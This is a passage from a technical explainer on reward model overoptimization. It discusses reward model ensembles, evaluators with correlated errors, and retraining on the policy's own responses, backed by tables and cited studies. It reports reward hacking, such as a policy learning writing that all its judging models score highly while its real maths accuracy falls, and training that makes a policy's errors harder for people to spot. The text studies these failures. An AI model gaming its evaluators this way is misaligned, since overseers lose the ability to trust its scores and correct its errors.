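|---|---|
| One reward model with a correlation of 0.6 | 1.06 |
| Four, with independent errors | 1.47 |
| Four, with half the error variance in common | 1.22 |
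| Any number, with half the error variance in common | at most 1.28 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the reward models have no shared bias, the gap between the policy's gold score and the best achievable gold score shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. If they share a bias, adding more of them only makes the policy fit that bias more exactly.

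*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles work well against overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a gold model supplies the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles only partly solved the problem. They reduced the exploitation of reward model errors, but several specific exploits still worked.

Using different language models as judges doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had learned ways of writing that all the evaluators scored highly. Preference-trained reward models may be even more alike, since many share a base model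 or training data.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

A developer can also collect new labels on what the policy now writes and retrain the reward model, so that its training data keeps up with the policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

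βd log k.

Four rounds would add 1.39βd compared with one, and sixteen would add twice as much. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It also implies that fresh labels do not reduce ordinary random error, which lowers α.

Razin and colleagues provide measurements of what such labels change. They trained five reward models, replacing different shares of an existing dataset with pairs written by the policy itself and labelled by the gold model:

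| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses | Score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

The reward model trained without any of the policy's own pairs is the most accurate on an ordinary benchmark but the least accurate on the responses it will have to score. Replacing half the data with the policy's pairs raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 5.3 points and barely lowered it elsewhere. Replacing all of it added only two more points and lowered accuracy on other responses by nearly 13, and the policy's responses may start to resemble those as training continues.

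The gold model in that experiment labelled the new pairs as reliably as the old ones, but people may not, because training on human approval can make a policy's errors harder to spot, as Wen and colleagues found. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Fresh labels are most likely to help if raters have the time and tools to check the responses, but this checking makes each round slower and more expensive.
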